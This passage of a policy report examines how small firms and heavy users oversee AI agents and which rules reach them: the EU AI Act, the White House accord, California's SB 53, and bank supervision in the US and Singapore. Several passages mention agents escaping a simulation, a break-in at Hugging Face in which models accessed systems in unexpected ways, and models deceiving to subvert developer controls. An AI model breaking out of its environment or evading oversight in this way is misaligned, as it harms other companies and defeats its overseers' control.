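The UK government found that 43% of micro businesses required two-factor login, compared with 47% of all businesses. Micro businesses make up most of the total, so the gap between them and larger businesses is wider than four points. If they are four-fifths of all businesses, the rate among larger ones would be about 63%. Only 30% of businesses monitored what users do on their systems, which is one of the few ways to spot an agent that an employee has connected without permission. The law firm Alston & Bird says the gap in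 resilience between larger and smaller organizations persists.

The survey now includes questions about AI. Only about a quarter of organizations that use, are adopting or are considering AI have security practices to manage its risks, according to the security company NCC Group. The figure for businesses is 24%, according to a summary on an official advice site, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026). The rate among actual users may be higher, because the group includes firms that are only considering AI and have nothing to protect yet. But even if those firms made up a third of the group and none had security practices, the rate among the rest would be only 36%.

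Small firms may also overrate their own defenses. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026) describes a US survey of 1,000 leaders of small and medium-sized businesses, run with the help of CISA. Most had basic security tools but overestimated what those tools protect against. This overconfidence probably makes small firms look better protected in other surveys than they are.

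Based on these figures, small firms will probably oversee agents less well than large ones. The figures are weaker evidence about late adopters in general, because some late adopters are large and some small firms adopt early. None of the surveys follows firms from before they start using agents.

There is a good argument that weak oversight matters little while a firm hardly uses agents. The number of mistakes that get through each month is roughly

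tasks × share done wrong × share of mistakes missed.

In the example below, agents get 2% of tasks wrong at every firm. The heavy user gives agents eight times as many tasks per worker as the late adopter. This is close to the gap in token use between OpenAI's heavy users and its typical customers, although tokens are only a rough guide to tasks.

| | Late adopter | Heavy user | Late adopter after catching up halfway |
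|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per worker each month | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Share of mistakes missed | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Mistakes missed per 100 workers | 10 | 16 | 40 |

The late adopter misses five times as large a share of its agents' mistakes as the heavy user does, but fewer mistakes get through in total because it uses agents less. It loses this advantage once it gives agents more than 16 tasks per worker, which is still far below the heavy user's level.

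The number of tasks is also a poor guide to how much harm one mistake can do. An agent that can pay suppliers could send a month's revenue to a fraudster the first time it runs, a loss that a large company could absorb but that might force a small one to close. Low use is a much better reason to skip oversight of a writing assistant than of an agent with access to the bank account.

### How quickly small firms could catch up

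Falling prices are the strongest reason to expect small firms to catch up. JPMorganChase found that firms that started paying for AI in 2019 spent about $50 a month at first, while those that started in 2024 spent about $20. The share of small firms that had ever paid for AI rose from 5.2% in 2023 to 17.7% at the end of 2025. Adoption took 77 months to reach 10% in the 2019 group and six months in the 2025 group. Users also pay more regularly, with about 1.7 regular users for every sporadic one in 2025, up from about 1.2 in 2023.

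Small firms are catching up much more slowly in how much they use AI. In 2025, 63% of the small firms paying for AI spent $40 a month or less, up from 38% in 2019. Firms that started in 2019 increased their spending over time to about $90 a month, but a year after starting, those that began in 2024 were spending only $29 a month. Falling prices explain some of this, because a firm can now get more for the same money. Still, many newcomers seem to buy one subscription and stop there.

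Money no longer seems to be the main obstacle to adoption. JPMorganChase found that at the end of 2025, 27.6% of employers with annual revenue of $250,000 or less had paid for AI, compared with 19% of one-person firms with higher revenue. The bank suggests that sole owners lack the time and skills to use AI. In the threshold model, the subscription is now a tiny part of the fixed cost, and most of the rest is the owner's or an employee's attention.

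Executives give similar reasons for holding back. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly finance chiefs, around the end of 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). More than 40% of their companies had not invested in AI in 2025. The most common reasons were that the technology was too immature (42%) and that staff lacked training (36%). Fewer than half of the smaller firms had invested by 2025, but many more planned to in 2026. Those plans look somewhat optimistic, since the U.S. Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 workers between December 2025 and early May 2026.

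Know-how can spread quickly if firms see good examples. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, researchers showed some firms how others had reorganized their work around AI, and those firms found 44% more uses for it. Indian mill owners changed comparatively little after receiving a written report on their own factories. But start-up founders are probably more eager to experiment, and trying a new use of AI is easier than changing a factory's routines.

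Hiring experienced people is a slower route. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) traced AI workers moving between more than 16,000 US companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had few layers of management and regularly ran experiments, but gained little when they hired from others. Small firms will struggle to compete for such people. The data end before companies used agents widely, and instructing an agent takes much less expertise than building a model.

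If agents could set themselves up, lack of time might no longer hold small firms back. An agent might connect to the accounting software, read last year's invoices, work out which jobs it could take over and propose its own permissions. The owner would only have to agree. The 42% of executives who consider AI immature could then change their minds within a few months of one another, and small firms might catch up much faster than the payment records suggest.

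Oversight would probably lag behind in that case. A person who connects an agent by hand has to decide which files it may open and learns something about how it works. If the agent connects itself, the owner may never learn what it can do. Setup would take minutes, but measuring the agent's error rate would still take months of comparing its work with somebody else's. A firm could therefore become a moderately heavy user while still checking its agents like a beginner, as in the last column of the table.

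Vendors could prevent some of this by having owners make the missing decisions during setup. For example, the agent could be unable to make payments until the owner names someone to review its work and sets a payment limit above which it must wait for approval. The reviewer might also get a short monthly list of what the agent did and a random sample of its work to check. These steps would take a small firm perhaps an hour at the start and less than an hour each month. Vendors would lose some sign-ups, however, and few are required to include these steps because some AI rules are less strict for small firms.

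## Rules in the EU, the US and banking: which firms they reach

Few AI rules depend on how heavily a firm uses agents. Lawmakers and supervisors have targeted companies that train the most capable models, sensitive uses such as hiring and lending, or industries that already have inspectors. In the EU, a software company can have agents write most of its code without any AI rule on how people check that code, but an eight-person firm that lets an agent screen job applicants will have several legal duties from December 2027.

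The table shows which rules apply to AI developers' internal use, to heavy users that build no models, and to small firms or late adopters. Most of the rules concern AI in general, but their definitions are broad enough to include agents.

| Rules | AI developers' internal use | Heavy users that build no models | Small firms and late adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model providers | Disputed | No | No |
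| EU AI Act, deployers (from December 2027) | Only for high-risk uses | Only for high-risk uses | Only for high-risk uses, with lower maximum fines |
| White House accord | Yes, at six companies, voluntarily | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above thresholds for computation and revenue | No | No |
| US bank supervision | No | Banks only | Banks only, scaled to size and risk |
| Singapore's guidelines for finance | No | Financial institutions only | Financial institutions only, scaled to risk |

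### Model providers in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop a model or system and put it on the market, and to deployers, which use one in their own work. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

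Lawyers disagree about how far these duties apply before a model goes on sale. The Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market. Under an explanatory note in the Act, the duties also should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the exemption covers every test of an unreleased model, an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face could fall outside the model rules, even if it harmed another company.

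Good arguments support a narrower reading. The text of the duty to reduce systemic risk mentions risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the duties on a version already on sale could extend to an unreleased one. An AI developer whose agents write the code for its products would also struggle to argue that this work is not essential to those products.

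The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Agents that escape from a simulation are outside the laboratory, but their escape is not a planned trial, so this exception brings fewer cases under the Act than it seems to.

The narrower reading looks stronger when the developer already sells a version of the model than it does for an entirely new model, which outsiders know least about.

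A firm that buys access to a model is not a provider, however heavily it uses the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another firm's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Very few companies that adapt a leading model to their own documents will come close to that threshold.

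### Human oversight of high-risk uses

The duties on deployers depend on what the AI system does. The high-risk list includes recruiting and managing workers, judging people's creditworthiness, grading exams and running critical infrastructure. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, suspend it if it poses a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Providers must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, which IMDA warned about in its advice on approval rates.

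Most agent work in firms is not on the high-risk list. An agent that screens job applications would normally count as high-risk, but one that books invoices or writes code would not. So the company that told its developers to double their output could let human review fall, as it did, without breaking these rules. Microsoft can also delete an invoice agent's prompts and responses after 20 days, because the six-month minimum retention period does not apply.

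EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare properly before the technical standards were ready. That is a reasonable argument about paperwork, but firms' use of agents is changing much faster than the rules are taking effect. The gap in use between OpenAI's heaviest and typical customers tripled in five months, while the delay for the listed uses is 16 months.

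The Act gives small deployers no general exemption from human oversight. It caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, and for larger firms at the higher of the two. A firm with a turnover of €2 million that breached its deployer duties would therefore face a fine of at most €60,000 (3% of turnover), not €15 million. The Act's other help for small firms, such as simpler technical documentation and priority access to supervised test environments, mostly benefits those that build AI.

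A late adopter that buys a recruiting agent in 2028 will therefore have the same basic duties as a bank that has used one for years. The law can require a competent overseer, but a small firm may have nobody independent of the hiring decision to appoint. The only person available may be the owner, who may also want the job filled quickly.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *AISN #83*, a newsletter issue by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), describes the commitments as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they include internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House is considering making them binding.

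The accord set no deadlines, and the companies agreed on dates only in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31 each company is due to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

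These commitments cover internal use more clearly than the EU's provider duties do. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant partly to ensure that models do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways". The break-in at Hugging Face was an obvious example of such access. The wording does not limit the controls to models on sale.

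Enforcement is the weak point. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no completed audit a year later. Much will also depend on whether auditors can publish what they find, as some of the assessors already embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI can.

The accord also leaves out some companies that train their own models, including Microsoft and Amazon. In May, Microsoft, Google and xAI did agree to share early versions of their models with the government for testing before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. But a company can use a model internally for months before that testing.

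The government's review process is hard to judge from outside. In a September 9 letter, the advocacy group ARI and its allies urged the president to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models under his June executive order (ARI, 2026). They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to such models. Companies have some good reasons to keep test details secret, such as not helping hackers, but those reasons do not justify hiding which companies and which stages of a model's life the framework covers.

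### SB 53 and internal use

California's SB 53, a binding law in effect since January 2026, covers companies' internal use of their own AI models. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

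Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. The public does not see the summaries, and the companies write the framework and the assessments themselves.

The law covers only very large harms. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Agents that break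 into another company's systems without injuring anyone might not meet any of these conditions.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's threshold. The fine alone would hardly deter a large developer, though a lawsuit by the state's attorney general could damage its reputation. The accord provides for outside auditors, which SB 53 does not require, but it is not legally binding.

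SB 53 also has gaps. A start-up that trains a model above the computation threshold but has little revenue does not have to assess internal use, although it must still report critical incidents. A firm that trains no such model has no duties under the law, however many agents it runs.

The law's future is uncertain because the White House has proposed overriding state AI laws. The proposal had not been enacted as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. If Congress passed it without an equivalent national duty, the US would lose its clearest legal requirement on AI developers' internal use of AI.

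### How bank supervisors treat agents

Banks are unusual among ordinary firms because government examiners already check how they manage risk. Until November, though, US guidance on models left agents out. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers the statistical models that banks use for jobs such as credit scoring, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

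Examiners will not criticise a bank just for ignoring the April guidance. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they will object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. In May, however, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quoted the OCC's view that banks might extend agentic AI to "material financial decisions".

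American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to work out how to handle agents. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* offers a more sympathetic explanation, that the technology changes too quickly for a fixed framework, but argues that banks still have to govern it. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that supervisors already have tools to check whether AI systems operate safely.

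In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that mainly concerns generative AI and agents. Its 16 components include permitted uses, human oversight, testing and suppliers. The most useful idea is to classify an AI system by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the amount of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

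Like IMDA's guidance, the OCC's framework distinguishes approving each action from monitoring the system. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the right level of human involvement may depend on how many actions the system takes and whether its mistakes can be reversed. Banks may also keep an inventory of their systems, recording what each one can access and when a person has to review it. An examiner who asks for that inventory could find agents that the bank's managers did not know about.

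The OCC's framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and that examiners need only treat it as a resource. But a bank that knows which questions an examiner may ask has a reason to prepare answers, so the framework will probably influence banks more than its legal status suggests.

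How much examiners' questions influence banks depends on what happens when an answer is poor. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that set a higher standard for criticizing banks, out of concern that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Examiners who can ask about an agent's permissions but seldom object to the answer will gather information without changing much.

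Examiners also adjust the depth of their work to a bank's size, complexity and risk. In a May announcement on reducing the burden on community banks, the OCC (2026) explained that most of them are well managed and engage in low-risk activities. That judgment was about banking as it stood, and a small bank with a payment agent would be riskier. The framework allows an examiner to treat it as riskier, provided the examiner learns about the agent.

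Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella organization published questions and risk tiers for AI in September. The OCC therefore supervises only about a fifth of banks, although that fifth includes the largest. The state playbook covers more banks, but the OCC framework covers more customers and money.

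Attorneys general have asked Congress to go further. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their request with the federal agencies' decision to leave agents out of the April guidance. The OCC has since partly addressed this omission, but only for the banks it supervises and without new requirements.

### Singapore, Britain and the euro area

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has set broader expectations in its October guidelines, which apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Institutions should meet part of the guidelines by October 2027 and the rest by October 2028. They should apply them in proportion to the nature and scale of their AI use, so an insurer that uses a single chatbot should need to do much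 less than a bank whose agents move money.

Institutions also remain responsible for AI that outside suppliers provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This matters for small institutions, which are likely to buy most of their agents. A small insurer cannot inspect a large vendor's model, but it can ask for logs and approval settings. A vendor that gets the same request from every insurer in Singapore has a reason to offer them.

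These guidelines cover AI agents from the start. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the earlier draft, lists agents among the systems that draft covered. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance. It may draw on a white paper it published with financial firms in July, described in Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). The paper proposes automatic checkpoints that record each action and check it against set limits before the agent carries it out.

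This kind of checkpoint could stop an agent from paying more than its limit, even when nobody has time to read each request. It would not stop a payment within the limit from going to the wrong supplier, so firms would still need people to check samples for mistakes the rules don't cover.

In 2023, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, published principles for managing models. Their definition of a model is broad enough to include AI that produces text, although the regulator did not write them for agents. The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so they don't cover many smaller banks.

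In the euro area, banks that use AI to judge individuals' creditworthiness will also have the AI Act's deployer duties. The Act lets them meet its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial law, so they don't need a second set of procedures. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that US and European regulators were scrutinizing agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions.

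### Capability, size or use

Thresholds based on a model's capability put the duty on the few companies that can change the model. A developer that fixes a dangerous behavior protects every customer, including small firms that could never find the problem themselves. These companies can also afford the work, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to know each one. The threshold is easy to check because developers know how much computation they use.

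Computation is only a rough measure of capability. If better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given ability each year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ calculations to train in 2026 would need only 10²⁵ a little over three years later, well below California's threshold. Regulators can respond by changing the threshold or, in the EU, by designating a model that falls below it, but only after they notice the problem.

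A capability threshold also misses firms that use AI heavily but build no models. Defenders of the threshold could argue that these firms already pay for many of their mistakes through lost customers, contract claims and lawsuits, so more rules would add cost without much safety. That argument is persuasive when a customer can trace a fault to the firm that caused it, but less so for a security hole in widely used software, where customers may never find out who caused their loss or that nobody had checked the code.

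Basing rules on firm size is easier to defend on cost grounds, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A procedure that costs $50,000 a year comes to $5 per worker in a firm of 10,000 and $200 per worker in a firm of 250. In the threshold model, adding $50,000 to a fixed cost of $100,000 raises the size at which an average firm adopts agents from 200 workers to 300. Applying a strict rule to every firm would therefore widen the gap in agent use between large and small firms, and firms just above 200 workers would have a reason to use agents without telling anyone.

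Agents weaken the link between a firm's size and the harm it can do. A 15-person company can sell an agent that handles payments for thousands of customers. Exempting that company as a small business would leave its customers relying on settings that no regulator has reviewed. Revenue is also a weak measure of the harm new AI developers can do, because they may spend heavily on training before they sell much.

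Defenders of size limits can argue that a small firm rarely harms many people, and that regulators with few staff should look first where most of the customers are. The CBA (2025), a lobby group for US consumer banks, makes a broader version of the cost argument, preferring targeted changes to existing supervision over a comprehensive overhaul. That makes sense for banks, which have examiners and established procedures to adjust, but retailers and software companies have no such supervision to build on.

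Rules that sort AI systems by use track the possible harm most closely, because they cover a small firm with a dangerous agent and leave alone a large firm with a harmless one. Compliance also costs little for most systems, which need little more than a quick classification. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it expected only 5 to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk.

However, classification depends on the firm. An owner who does not know that an accounting software update included an agent cannot classify it, and one who does know has a reason to choose the lowest tier. The EU's fixed list of high-risk uses removes some of that discretion but lags behind new uses. An agent that starts paying suppliers next year will not become high-risk under the Act unless lawmakers or the Commission add that use to the list.

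A list of uses, such as the EU's high-risk list, also doesn't account for volume. Suppose an agent issues refunds of $200 each and gets 2% of them wrong. The mistakes cost $200 a month at 50 refunds and $200,000 a month at 50,000, although the use and the harm from each mistake are the same. Under the OCC's framework, examiners can consider volume when they judge how much human involvement is enough.

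Volume could serve as an additional test for ordinary firms, and it would be better to count actions than tokens. If a firm's agents take more than a certain number of actions in customers' accounts, or make more than a certain number of changes to software it sells, a regulator might require the firm to check a random sample and keep the results.

The objection on proportionality would be weaker than for most rules, because the sample does not have to grow in proportion to the work. Checking 300 random actions and finding no serious fault suggests a fault rate below about 1%, whether the agent took 10,000 actions or a million. At five minutes each, the check takes 25 hours. Firms could still avoid the rule by splitting work among vendors or defining an action broadly, and a sample of 300 would often miss a rare but disastrous mistake. Agents that can cause such a mistake would still need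 limits based on what they are used for, however seldom they run.
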